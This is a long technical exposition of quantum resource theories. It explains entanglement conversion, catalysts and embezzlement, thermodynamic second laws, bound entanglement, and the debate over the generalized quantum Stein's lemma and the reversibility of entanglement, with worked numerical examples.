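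B ranks above A because B becomes A with probability 0.5, while A becomes B with probability 0.46. C ranks above B because C becomes B with probability 0.5, while B becomes C with probability 0.24. But A ranks above C, because A becomes C with probability 0.37, while C becomes A with probability 0.25, so the ranking is circular.

The numbers E_k are also not additive. One standard pair can never become the state (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but two pairs together have the list (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and can become that state with certainty. Vidal concludes that a measure of entanglement should not be required from the outset to be additive. Entropy is additive, and it determines the conversion rate when very many copies are converted together. Borrowing another entangled state can also allow some conversions that would otherwise be impossible, as the next section explains.

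An answer this complete exists only for pure states shared by two parties. A *mixed* state leaves something uncertain, such as which of several pure states a source produced. *Entanglement in quantum information theory* points out that majorization gives no direct criterion for converting mixed states. Chitambar and Gour report that with more than three parties, LOCC can convert a typical pure state into only a vanishingly small fraction of the other states.

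### Other free operations, other resources

Chitambar and Gour trace the name "resource theory" to unpublished work by Benjamin Schumacher in 2003 and to a 2008 paper by Gour and Robert Spekkens. By then physicists were applying the pattern to other resources by changing what counts as free.

| Resource | What the agent lacks | Free states | Free operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | A way to send quantum systems | Separable states | LOCC |
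| Asymmetry | A shared direction, clock or other reference | States that look the same from every orientation | Operations that look the same from every orientation |
| Athermality | Systems out of balance with surroundings at one temperature | Thermal equilibrium at that temperature | Adding equilibrium systems, interactions that conserve total energy, discarding |
| Coherence | Superpositions of certain chosen levels | Mixtures of those levels | Several competing definitions |

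Asymmetry is a resource for two people who can talk but have no common landmarks. Alice can't tell Bob over the phone which way she means by "up", but she can send him a gyroscope that points that way. The theory also extends the conservation laws that follow from symmetry, which apply to isolated systems. Monotones of asymmetry can replace these laws for systems that exchange something with their surroundings.

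Athermality differs from the thermodynamics of Lieb and Yngvason, in which lowering a weight is free. Here the agent has to account for all energy, and only heat at the temperature of the surroundings is free. Equilibrium states are almost the only possible choice of free states. If any other state were free, the agent could combine many copies of it to produce any state to any accuracy, and nothing would be a resource. Equilibrium states are also the only ones that yield no work no matter how many copies the agent collects.

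The resource theory of coherence starts from the free states, which don't determine the free operations. Researchers have proposed at least five sets of free operations, which permit different conversions. Under the strictest set, which includes only operations an agent can build entirely from free steps, almost no pure state can become another.

### The founding postulate

In all these theories, free operations can't convert free states into resource states. Brandão and Gour (2015) call this condition the *free operations postulate* in *A Reversible Framework for Resource Theories*. Without it, an agent could make as much of the resource as it wanted, so the resource would not be scarce. In the notation used here, the postulate follows from transitivity. If 0 ≽ x and x ≽ y, then 0 ≽ y, so anything an agent can make from a free state is free.

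The condition is weak because it concerns only what happens to free states. Brandão and Gour explain that one can't simply add a requirement that free operations never make a resource "more" of a resource, since that presupposes a total order, which most theories lack.

The postulate is also easy to apply too narrowly, because an operation can satisfy it on the systems it acts on and still create the resource when other systems are present. Suppose that Alice and Bob each hold one system and can swap them. If the two systems start in a separable state, they are still in one after the swap. But Chitambar and Gour point out that Alice and Bob could each first entangle their system with a second one in their own laboratory, which LOCC allows. They share no entanglement before the swap, but afterwards each holds one half of two entangled pairs. To exclude such cases, most theories require a free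 operation to remain free when it acts on part of a larger system, which is the compatibility between order and combination from the first section. Some models in the foundations of quantum mechanics lack this structure, and in them two free states can together form a resource.

The postulate also provides monotones without any knowledge of how the free operations work in detail. If no physical process can increase a given measure of distance between states, then M(x), the distance from x to the nearest free state, is a monotone. A free operation cannot increase the distance between x and that free state, and by the postulate the free state remains free, so the new x is at most as far from its nearest free state as the old x was. Brandão and Gour note that M is a monotone under every set of operations that satisfies the postulate for the same free states.

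## Catalysts and borrowed resources, from 1999

In the thermodynamics of Lieb and Yngvason, borrowing never makes an impossible conversion possible, because anyone can divide a system into small parts and convert them one at a time. A single entangled pair can't be divided like that, and Jonathan and Plenio showed in *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states* (1999) that for such pairs a loan can help. In their example, Alice and Bob share a state that local operations and phone calls (LOCC) can't turn into the one they want. If an "entanglement banker" called Scrooge lends them a second entangled state, they can make the conversion with certainty and give back exactly the state they borrowed.

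The lent state is a *catalyst*. In general, a catalyst for turning x into y is an object z such that x + z ≽ y + z, although x alone does not convert into y. The name comes from chemistry, although a chemical catalyst usually only speeds up a reaction that could in principle happen without it.

In *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (2023), Lipka-Bartosik, Wilming and Ng trace the word's first use in this field to a 1997 experiment with two atoms and an empty cavity that can hold light. An excited atom interacts with the cavity just long enough to have an even chance of leaving a photon there, and a second atom then absorbs the photon if there is one. This leaves the two atoms entangled and the cavity empty again.

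### Jonathan and Plenio's example

Let x be the state with the list (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and y the state with the list (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). By Nielsen's theorem, x ≽ y exactly when no partial sum for x exceeds the corresponding sum for y.

| Entries added | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The second row rules out x ≽ y, and the first rules out y ≽ x, so the states are incomparable. Without help, Alice and Bob can turn x into y with a probability of at most 80%.

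Now Scrooge lends them z, with the list (0.6, 0.4). To get the list of a combined state, multiply every entry of one list by every entry of the other and sort the results:

- x + z: 0.24, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04, each of them twice
- y + z: 0.30 and 0.20 once each, then 0.15, 0.10 and 0, each of them twice

| Entries added | x + z | y + z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
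| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

No sum on the left exceeds the sum beside it on the right, so x + z ≽ y + z. The fourth row corresponds to the condition that failed before. The two largest entries of y add up to only 0.75, but the four largest entries of y + z come from all three of y's nonzero entries and add up to 0.80, which is just enough.

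In this conversion, one of Vidal's monotones, E₃ (the sum of all entries from the third onwards), rises from 0.2 for x to 0.25 for y. Alice and Bob can't raise it by themselves, but they can with a loan that they repay exactly. So a monotone that limits what holders can do alone may not limit them once they can borrow. The entropy of entanglement falls from 1.72 to 1.5 bits, so entropy alone would allow the conversion with or without the loan.

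### Which loans help

Jonathan and Plenio prove that a maximally entangled state, such as the standard pair (0.5, 0.5), is never a catalyst. Adding a standard pair splits every entry of x into two equal halves, so the first 2k entries have the same sum as the first k did before. The same is true for y, so any condition that failed before still fails. Roughly, a state with too little entanglement doesn't help enough, and if it has too much, Alice and Bob can't return it intact.

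Some limits hold whichever catalyst Alice and Bob borrow. The largest entry of a combined list is the product of the two lists' largest entries, and the smallest is the product of their smallest. The catalyst contributes the same factor before and after the conversion, so Alice and Bob still can't lower the largest entry of their own state or raise the smallest.

Borrowing a state and returning it unchanged cannot make conversion certain in either direction between the incomparable states from the previous section, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), because turning the first into the second would lower the largest entry and the reverse would raise the smallest. The same argument covers every incomparable pair of three-level states. A catalyst can therefore make a conversion certain only when the states have at least four levels, as in the example above.

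When a conversion can't be guaranteed, borrowing a state can still make it more likely. The highest probability of turning (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is 80% without help and about 90% with a borrowed state of (0.65, 0.35). (The paper prints these two states in the opposite order, for which its own formula gives 50%.) Borrowing can also reduce the risk of losing all the entanglement in an attempt to concentrate it. If Alice and Bob have the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and want any maximally entangled state with two or three levels, the best procedure leaves them with no entanglement 20% of the time on their own, but only about 8% of the time with a suitable catalyst.

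Catalysts are hard to find because comparing two combined lists requires sorting them first. Jonathan and Plenio knew no general formula for the sorting, so they searched numerically. Klimesh and Turgut later found the exact conditions under which a catalyst exists. *Catalysis of entanglement manipulation for mixed states* shows that catalysts can help with mixed states too.

### What an exact repayment guarantees

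Additive monotones, unlike E₃, still hold when the agent can borrow. If M is additive and x + z ≽ y + z, then

M(x) + M(z) = M(x + z) ≥ M(y + z) = M(y) + M(z),

and M(z) cancels, leaving M(x) ≥ M(y). Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues add a converse that they credit to Fritz. If a theory has a complete family of monotones and even one example of catalysis, then at least one monotone in the family isn't additive. A later section gives a general theorem on when catalysis is impossible.

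The cancellation requires the same z on both sides, but in practice a borrower may return the catalyst slightly changed, or looking the same but correlated with the borrower's system. Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues point out that a correlated catalyst can spread those correlations to the next system it is used on. They classify types of catalysis by which of these defects each type permits.

Scrooge can lend z again to someone who holds a fresh copy of x, but a borrower who starts from a different state generally can't return z intact. In *Quantum Qomrades*, a doctoral thesis on auxiliary systems, Son (2025) proves that in a broad class of resource theories, a catalyst that must come back unchanged whatever the starting state gives no advantage. In the theories where such a catalyst does help, it spreads the resource to other systems while keeping its own state.

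A catalyst can also serve as memory. In theories that allow only steps that keep no record of what happened earlier, even a free state can be a useful catalyst because it can store something temporarily. Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues illustrate the general idea with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle is unsolvable with two rods but becomes solvable with a third, even though that rod is empty at the beginning and at the end. Son shows that several models of quantum thermodynamics that otherwise permit different conversions become equivalent when catalysts are used as memory.

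Son compares this with dynamic programming, in which a computer solves a large problem by first solving smaller ones and storing the answers. In the quantum algorithms Son studies, the number of successive steps grows exponentially with the number of recursion levels. Auxiliary states that act as stored instructions reduce the number of steps exponentially, but the computer needs exponentially more qubits at once.

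### Embezzlement

Suppose now that Scrooge accepts a state that is almost, but not exactly, the one he lent. van Dam and Hayden (2002), in *Embezzling Entangled Quantum States*, showed that Alice and Bob can then have any entangled state they like. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2003.) The state they borrow is

μ(n) = (|11⟩ + |22⟩/√2 + |33⟩/√3 + … + |nn⟩/√n)/√C(n), where C(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

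Its list is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n, each divided by C(n), which is roughly the natural logarithm of n. If Alice and Bob held a standard pair as well as μ(n), each entry would split into two equal halves. Here are the first few entries of both lists, before division by C(n).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| μ(n) and a standard pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

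The lists agree at every even position. At the odd positions the second list is lower, by 1/2, then 1/12, then 1/30. For any even n, the differences over the first n positions add up to less than ln 2, about 0.69. Each list totals about ln n, so the two differ in only about ln 2/ln n of their weight.

Alice and Bob therefore relabel their levels, each in their own laboratory and without communicating, so that the largest entry of the state they have takes the place of the largest entry of the state they want, and so on down the list. The relabelled state has exactly as much entanglement as μ(n), but it is nearly indistinguishable from μ(n) together with a standard pair. Van Dam and Hayden compare this to a puzzle in which six pieces with a total area of 59 seem to cover a triangle with an area of 60.

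For a target state with m levels on each side, they prove that the fidelity, a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical states, is at least 1 − log m/log n. An error of ε or less therefore requires n to be about m^(1/ε). For a standard pair and an error of 0.01, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ levels. Each laboratory needs only 100 qubits to hold that many levels. An error of 0.001 would take 1000 qubits.

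Van Dam and Hayden conclude that with unrestricted catalysts and any tolerance for error, however small, every state is effectively reachable from every other. The convertibility order then no longer distinguishes any state from another. A fixed catalyst μ(n) is still limited, because it can't supply states with far more levels than n.

The kind of resource borrowed matters as well as the amount. *Renyi-entropic bounds on quantum communication* considers how much quantum communication two parties need to convert one shared state into another. If they may share any entangled state they choose beforehand and can tolerate some error, they need none. If they may share only maximally entangled states, they can still need some, no matter how many they have. Leung and Wang (2013), in *Characteristics of Universal Embezzling Families*, found infinitely many other embezzling families, none of which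 allows exact embezzlement.

### Why additivity does not prevent it

The entropy of entanglement is additive, and embezzlement doesn't violate it. If z comes back as z′, the inequality from before becomes

M(y) ≤ M(x) + M(z) − M(z′).

With exact repayment, the last two terms cancel. With approximate repayment, the borrower gains the amount by which M has dropped in the lent state. This drop, M(z) − M(z′), need not be small even when z and z′ are very close in the usual sense. For example, the entropy of a list with 2¹⁰⁰ entries can be anything up to 100 bits, so changing 1% of the list's weight can change its entropy by about 1% of 100 bits, or one bit, which is what a standard pair contains. The state μ(2¹⁰⁰) has about 56 bits of entanglement, so Scrooge is unlikely to notice the loss of one.

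Van Dam and Hayden use the same estimate in reverse to show that no other loan could do much better, even if Alice and Bob can exchange classical messages. To supply a fixed amount of entanglement with an error of δ, the lent state needs a number of qubits roughly proportional to 1/δ. Limiting the size of the loan therefore sets a minimum error. A lender who wants to allow loans of any size has to measure the damage in terms of M.

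### A family of second laws

In thermodynamics, it matters just as much how exactly the borrower repays. Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, studied small systems in surroundings at a temperature T, the theory of athermality from the previous section. The holder may also use a machine that returns to its original state, which makes the machine a catalyst. For large systems, a conversion is possible if it doesn't raise the *free energy*, which is the average energy minus T times the entropy. For small ones there is a whole family of free energies, one for each number α ≥ 0:

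F_α = kT · D_α − kT log Z, with D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log(p₁^α q₁^(1−α) + p₂^α q₂^(1−α) + …).

Here p_i is the probability that the system is at level i, q_i is the same probability in thermal equilibrium, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Z depends only on the energy levels and the temperature. D_α measures how far the system is from equilibrium. As α approaches 1, F_α becomes the ordinary free energy. F₀ determines how much work the holder can reliably extract from the state, and the limit of F_α as α goes to infinity determines how much work the holder needs to create the state.

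If the state has no superpositions of different energies, a conversion with some catalyst is possible exactly when none of these free energies rises. For states with such superpositions, Brandão and colleagues give similar conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. In a large system without strong long-range correlations, all the F_α are nearly equal, which explains why a single second law is enough for steam engines.

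The simplest case is a system whose levels all have the same energy. Free operations can then only make a list more even, the opposite of what they do to entanglement. Jonathan and Plenio's example therefore runs in reverse, and borrowing (0.6, 0.4) lets the list (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) become (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The condition on F_α becomes that the *Rényi entropy* H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) must not fall. H_α becomes the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1.

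| α | H_α of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), in bits | H_α of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.32 |

These entropies are additive, so a catalyst can't remove the constraints they impose. The conditions found by Klimesh and Turgut amount to the same requirement for every α, including negative values. Brandão and colleagues can drop the negative ones because they also let the holder borrow a pure state and return it with an arbitrarily small error.

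How many of these laws apply depends on the standard for returning the catalyst.

| How the catalyst comes back | What limits the conversion |
|---|---|
| Exactly, or so that a small amount of work ε would restore it | Every F_α with α ≥ 0 |
| With an error of at most ε/log N, where N is its number of levels | Only the ordinary free energy |
| With an error of at most ε, whatever its size | Nothing |

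Under the middle standard, the permitted error shrinks as the catalyst grows. By the estimate above, the catalyst's entropy can then change only by about ε, so the ordinary second law still holds. Some of the other free energies can still change a lot. F₀, for example, depends on how many levels have a nonzero probability, and even a tiny shift in probability can raise that number from 1 to N. Under the loosest standard, someone could pump heat from a cold body to a hot one and leave the catalyst almost unchanged. Brandão and colleagues use a catalyst with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as van Dam and Hayden did.

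### Limits on the lender

Ng, Mančinska and colleagues (2014), in *Limits to catalysis in quantum thermodynamics*, asked how small the damage to a catalyst of a given size can be. Suppose that all levels have the same energy and someone wants to turn a random bit, with the list (1/2, 1/2), into a bit that is certainly 0. Let the borrowed catalyst have eight levels with the probabilities

(1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 0, 0, 0, 0).

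Together with the random bit, its nonzero probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and four times 1/16. But these are also the probabilities of a catalyst with the list

(1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16, 1/16, 1/16)

next to a bit that is certainly 0. The holder only has to relabel the levels. The randomness has moved into the catalyst, and a quarter of the catalyst's probability is now in a different place.

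For a system with m levels and a catalyst with n levels, where n is a power of m, Ng and colleagues prove that the smallest possible error is (m − 1)/(1 + (m − 1) log_m n). For a single bit this is 1/(1 + log₂ n), which gives 1/4 when n = 8. An error of 0.01 requires a catalyst with 2⁹⁹ levels, almost as large as van Dam and Hayden's.

Limiting the energy can have the same effect as limiting the size. Ng and colleagues show that a catalyst with infinitely many levels still can't supply work with arbitrarily small error if its average energy is bounded and Z is finite, conditions that many ordinary physical systems meet. They think this resolves the puzzle. *Toward physical realizations of thermodynamic resource theories* (2015) objects that the restrictions leave embezzlement possible with some infinite catalysts, and Ng and colleagues also expect exceptions. One likely case is a system with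 infinitely many levels below some maximum energy. Infinitely many of those levels must have almost the same energy, so they would behave much like the equal-energy levels in the example.

### Quantum fields as lenders

The state μ(n) has no limit as n goes to infinity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite value. So for two decades, embezzlement seemed to need an endless sequence of ever larger borrowed states. In 2024, van Luijk, Stottmeister and colleagues found in *Relativistic Quantum Fields Are Universal Entanglement Embezzlers* that a single infinite system works for every target state and every level of precision.

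Their example is a quantum field, such as the electromagnetic field, in which Alice controls one region of space and Bob controls the rest. Physicists had long known that the entanglement between two such regions is infinite even in a vacuum. Van Luijk and colleagues describe what Alice can do and measure with a *von Neumann algebra*, a collection of operators that mathematicians sort into types I, II and III. All finite systems are of type I. No state of a type I or II system can be used for embezzlement, because for each state the error for some targets comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. Every state of a type III₁ system works, and relativistic quantum fields are of this type under very general conditions. *Embezzlement of entanglement, quantum fields, and the classification of von Neumann algebras* (2024), a longer paper with the proofs, adds that infinite chains of quantum spins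 may work too.

Nobody has worked out the explicit operations for doing this, even for a field without interactions, and van Luijk and colleagues leave it as an open problem. They show that for any fixed error, Alice and Bob need to act only on finite regions that don't touch, but the regions must grow and move closer together as the error shrinks. Recent work argues that the algebras are of type II once gravity is taken into account, in which case there would be nothing to embezzle from.

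## Whether one number is enough for many copies, 1996 to 2026

Converting many copies of a state together can reduce the number of monotones needed from many to one. In thermodynamics, one of the standards for returning a catalyst has the same effect.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold n copies of x and want as many copies of y as possible. The *conversion rate* R(x → y) is the largest number r such that, as n grows, free operations can turn n copies of x into about rn copies of y with an error that tends to zero. The error is the *trace distance* ε between the state they get and the state they want, measured for the whole batch rather than for each copy separately. If someone receives one of these two states at random, the best measurement identifies it with probability (1 + ε)/2, which rises from 1/2 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1.

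### Pure states

In 1996 Charles Bennett and colleagues showed in *Concentrating Partial Entanglement by Local Operations* that local operations can turn many copies of a pure entangled state into standard pairs with almost no loss. If the state has entropy of entanglement E, n copies yield nE pairs, minus an amount that grows only like log n.

For pairs with the list (0.8, 0.2), E is about 0.722 bits. Alice counts how many of her n systems are at the less likely level, without finding out which ones. All arrangements with the same count k are equally likely, so she and Bob now share a maximally entangled state with as many levels as there are ways to choose k systems out of n. By Nielsen's theorem they can turn it into standard pairs. They lose only the entropy of the count. On average, they keep about 68.1 of the 72.2 bits of entropy in 100 copies, and about 7212 of the 7219 bits in 10,000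 copies.

For the reverse conversion, Alice makes n copies of the state in her own laboratory, compresses Bob's halves into about nE qubits and teleports these to him, using one standard pair per qubit. Converting ψ into standard pairs and then those pairs into φ gives R(ψ → φ) = E(ψ)/E(φ) for any two entangled pure states.

Many copies of the two incomparable states (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) can therefore be converted into each other. Their entropies are 1.5 and about 1.522 bits, so each copy of the first yields about 0.986 copies of the second, and each copy of the second yields about 1.015 copies of the first. The product of the two rates is 1. A theory is *reversible* if R(x → y) · R(y → x) = 1 for any two resources x and y. (A later section gives a rate formula for resource theories in general.) Single copies could not be converted because particular entries in the lists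 were too large or too small. With many copies, nearly all the weight lies on entries of roughly the same size, about 2^(−nE), so the shape of the original list hardly matters.

According to *Concentrating entanglement by local actions*, entropy is also the only additive measure of pure-state entanglement that LOCC can't raise, up to a constant factor. If M is such a measure and equals 1 for a standard pair, then turning n copies of ψ into nE(ψ) pairs implies M(ψ) ≥ E(ψ), and the reverse conversion implies M(ψ) ≤ E(ψ). But the conversions are only approximate, so the argument also requires *asymptotic continuity*, which roughly means that if two states are within ε of each other, their values of M differ by at most about ε times the number of qubits. The Rényi entropies from the previous section lack this property. They are additive monotones for exact conversions but still differ from E,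 because a tiny error in a batch of n copies can change them by an amount proportional to n.

### Yield and cost of mixed states

The *distillable entanglement* E_d(ρ) is the number of standard pairs that Alice and Bob can get per copy of a state ρ, and the *entanglement cost* E_c(ρ) is the number they need per copy to make ρ. The two can differ if ρ is mixed, but E_d can't exceed E_c, because otherwise Alice and Bob could end up with more pairs than they started with by making copies of ρ and distilling them. The theory is reversible if E_d and E_c are equal for every state.

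Under LOCC, a state's cost and yield can differ. The extreme case is *bound entanglement*, discovered in the late 1990s, where a state has a positive cost but a yield of zero.

Transposing only Bob's part of a state's matrix shows how this can happen. If the state is separable, the result is again a valid state. This is also true of some entangled states, and all states that pass the test are called *PPT states*, for "positive partial transpose". Any number of copies of a PPT state is still a PPT state, and LOCC can turn PPT states only into PPT states. The overlap of a PPT state with a maximally entangled state of M levels is at most 1/M, which is 1/2 for a standard pair. Alice and Bob can therefore never get close to even one standard pair, however many copies of a PPT state they start with.

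So no single number can determine all the rates under LOCC. For a bound entangled state, the number would have to be zero because no entanglement can be distilled from the state, and positive because making the state uses up entanglement. Ganardi, Kondra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Second Law of Entanglement Manipulation with Entanglement Battery* that catalysts don't restore reversibility either, since bound entanglement exists even when they are used.

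### Making more operations free

Perhaps entanglement is irreversible only because LOCC is too small a set of free operations. *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (Lami, 2024) traces this idea to Martin Plenio, who asked in 2005 whether a larger set would make entanglement reversible. LOCC is defined by what people can do in laboratories, whereas the second law of thermodynamics forbids one kind of outcome and allows any machine that doesn't produce it. The counterpart for entanglement is the set of *non-entangling* operations, which contains every operation that turns separable states only into separable states. It is the largest set that satisfies the free operations postulate, and it even includes swapping Alice's and Bob's systems, which most theories exclude.

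In *Entanglement Theory and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2008), Fernando Brandão and Plenio also allowed operations on n copies that create a little entanglement, as long as the total amount, not just the amount per copy, tends to zero as n grows. They measured this amount by the *generalized robustness*, the smallest s such that mixing one part of the state with s parts of some other state gives a separable state. They claimed that when these operations are free, all entanglement is reversible and one measure determines every rate.

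That measure starts from the *relative entropy*

D(ρ‖σ) = Tr ρ(log₂ ρ − log₂ σ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Let E_R(ρ) be the smallest value of D(ρ‖σ) for any separable σ. Two copies of a state can have less than twice the E_R of one, so Brandão and Plenio used the *regularized* version, E_R^∞(ρ), which is the limit of E_R(n copies of ρ)/n. For pure states it equals the entropy of entanglement and gives the rates that Bennett and colleagues had found.

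### Testing for entanglement

The claim depended on a theorem about detecting fakes, the *generalized quantum Stein's lemma*. Lami explains it with a device that supposedly produces copies of an entangled state ρ. A buyer suspects that it produces something separable instead, and measures n outputs together to decide. If the probability of rejecting a genuine device must stay below a fixed level, the lowest possible probability of accepting a fake shrinks like 2^(−cn), and the lemma gives c.

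If the only possible fake always produces copies of σ, then c = D(ρ‖σ) by the ordinary Stein's lemma. For example, if a coin is supposed to land heads 80% of the time and the fake is a fair coin, c is about 0.278, so each extra toss makes the fake about 1.21 times less likely to pass.

Entanglement is harder to test because the fake may be any separable state of the whole batch. Alice's n systems may be entangled with one another, and so may Bob's, but hers may not be entangled with his. The generalized lemma is that c = E_R^∞(ρ) even in this case.

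A good test can be used to distill entanglement. Suppose that a test nearly always accepts n copies of ρ and accepts any separable batch with a probability of at most 1/M. An operation can run this test and output a maximally entangled state of M levels if the batch passes, or a suitable separable state if it fails. Given a separable batch, the operation produces a mixture in which the entangled state has a weight of at most 1/M, and such a mixture is still separable. The operation is therefore non-entangling, even though one of its steps creates entanglement. Given n copies of ρ, it yields log₂ M standard pairs, or about cn.

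Brandão and Plenio had already calculated that the cost under their operations is E_R^∞(ρ). If the lemma is true, the yield is the same, and the theory is reversible.

### A state that loses 41% on a round trip

Lami and Regula (2021), in *No second law of entanglement manipulation after all*, asked what happens when free operations may create no entanglement at all. Their example, called ω here, is a state of two three-level systems. Alice and Bob share one of these three states, each with probability 1/3, and don't know which:

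(|11⟩ − |22⟩)/√2, (|11⟩ − |33⟩)/√2, (|22⟩ − |33⟩)/√2.

One standard pair is enough to make one copy of ω. Alice picks one of the three at random and phones Bob to tell him which. They relabel the levels of their pair to match, then forget which one she picked.

Kondra, Brinster and colleagues (2026) give a short argument for an upper limit on the yield in *Very Strong Irreversibility of Quantum Entanglement*. Let σ be the separable state in which both systems are at the same level, chosen at random from the three. The probability that ω passes any given test is at most 1.5 times the probability that σ does. For n copies the factor is 1.5ⁿ. A non-entangling operation turns n copies of σ into a separable state, whose overlap with a maximally entangled state of M levels is at most 1/M. The same operation applied to n copies of ω therefore gives an overlap of at most 1.5ⁿ/M. For that overlap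 to be close to 1, M can't be much larger than 1.5ⁿ, which allows at most log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 standard pairs per copy. Lami and Regula show that Alice and Bob can reach this yield.

To prove that non-entangling operations can't make ω from fewer standard pairs, Lami and Regula use the partial transpose. Let N be the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of a state's matrix after transposing Bob's side. N is 1 for a separable state, M for a maximally entangled state of M levels and 2 for ω. It multiplies when states are combined, so it is 2ⁿ for n copies of ω. Non-entangling operations can raise N, but not by much. The matrix of a maximally entangled state of M levels equals M times one separable state minus M − 1 times another, and a non-entangling operation keeps both states separable, so N is at most M + (M − 1) = 2M − 1 afterwards. Making n copies of ω exactly therefore requires 2M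 − 1 ≥ 2ⁿ, which takes almost n standard pairs. To allow for small errors, Lami and Regula replace N with a variant called the *tempered negativity* and find that the required rate is exactly one standard pair per copy.

So if Alice and Bob turn 1000 standard pairs into copies of ω and then back into pairs, they end up with about 585. Lending them extra entangled systems leaves both rates unchanged if the number of qubits lent grows more slowly than n. Lami and Regula contrast entanglement with coherence and athermality, which are reversible when all operations that create none of the resource are free. They knew of no other quantum resource that was irreversible under such a large set of operations.

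### The gap in the proof and its repair

This result did not contradict Brandão and Plenio, whose operations may create a little entanglement. But in 2022 Berta, Brandão, Plenio and four colleagues reported in *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* that the argument for the lemma, published in 2010, was wrong. This left Brandão and Plenio's theory without a proof. One of the seven had noticed a mistake in a recent preprint that used the same methods, which led them back to the original argument.

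The 2010 proof used the fact that the order of the n systems doesn't matter, which makes a batch look like n identical, independent copies apart from a few defects. It then treated the defects' effect on the relative entropy as negligible, but the argument for that step failed. Without that step, nobody knew whether a test could achieve c = E_R^∞(ρ), although the proof that no test can do better was sound. The reversibility of entanglement and the general framework of Brandão and Gour were therefore unproven again. Berta and colleagues recovered the result for coherence by another method, but they could neither repair the general lemma nor find a counterexample.

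In January 2024, Yamasaki and Kuroiwa announced a new proof in *Generalized quantum Stein's lemma*. The proof used a bound from other papers, and after an issue was found in those papers, they added a note that their analysis was no longer a complete proof. Yamasaki and Masahito Hayashi later wrote that bounds of this kind are not tight enough for this purpose.

Two independent proofs followed in August 2024. Hayashi and Yamasaki (2024), in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories*, argue by contradiction. If even the best test did worse than the lemma states, some separable batches would pass the test as copies of ρ unusually often. They mix these batches with the separable batches closest to n copies of ρ in relative entropy. The mixture is also separable, and they show that it would be even closer to the n copies, which is impossible.

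Their proof needs only a few assumptions about the free states:

- They form a closed set, and any mixture of free states is free.
- Combining free states gives a free state.
- At least one free state gives every possible measurement result a nonzero probability.

The lemma therefore applies to coherence, athermality and many other resources with finitely many levels. Lami's proof keeps all five of Brandão and Plenio's original assumptions. Its main tool is "blurring", which adds noise to a batch so that the batch spreads over others with nearly the same composition.

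Both proofs appeared in journals in 2025, according to the references in *A Generalized quantum Stein lemma on von Neumann algebras* (2026). *The regularized channel Rényi divergence is continuous* (2026) describes both as complete and adds another proof. Mazzola, Sutter and Renner (2026) repair the original argument in *Robust generalized quantum Stein's lemma*. If one copy in a batch of a million is replaced, the trace distance from a perfect batch can be large, because a measurement may detect the replacement. Mazzola and colleagues instead use a *Wasserstein distance*, which roughly measures what share of the batch has changed. They prove that the relative entropy of entanglement per copy changes little when this distance is small, so a few defects have little effect on it. Girardi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised quantum Stein's lemma more robust than ever*, extend the lemma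 to every source that is close to identical copies in this sense.

With the lemma in place, Hayashi and Yamasaki prove that R(ρ → σ) = E_R^∞(ρ)/E_R^∞(σ) under Brandão and Plenio's operations, whenever both values are positive. For ω, this makes the yield and the cost both 0.585. Under the strict rule, the yield is also 0.585 but the cost is 1, so allowing the operations to create a little entanglement changes only the cost.

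### How much is a little entanglement?

Both theorems are correct, but it is still disputed whether Brandão and Plenio's operations should count as free. Lami and Regula object that the entanglement these operations create is small only when measured by the generalized robustness. The *standard robustness* differs only in requiring the state mixed in to be separable. By this measure, or by the *negativity*, which is (N − 1)/2, the operations must create an amount of entanglement that grows exponentially with n to make ω reversible. If the amount created, by either measure, must grow more slowly, ω still has an entanglement cost of 1 and yields 0.585. Choosing the entanglement cost as the measure would have the opposite effect and make the whole theory trivial. Lami and Regula see no physical reason to prefer the generalized robustness, and compare its use to a thermodynamics in which operations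 need not conserve energy.

Hayashi and Yamasaki reply that thermodynamics also relies on idealized processes that nobody can carry out exactly. Their set of operations includes everything physically possible for Alice and Bob, so the limits it implies will still hold with any future technology.

That is a good defence of E_R^∞ as an upper limit, because LOCC is part of the larger set and so no LOCC procedure can beat the ratio E_R^∞(ρ)/E_R^∞(σ). It is weaker as a defence of E_R^∞ as a description of what Alice and Bob can achieve, because E_R^∞ is positive for every entangled state, including the bound entangled states, from which LOCC can extract no pure entanglement.

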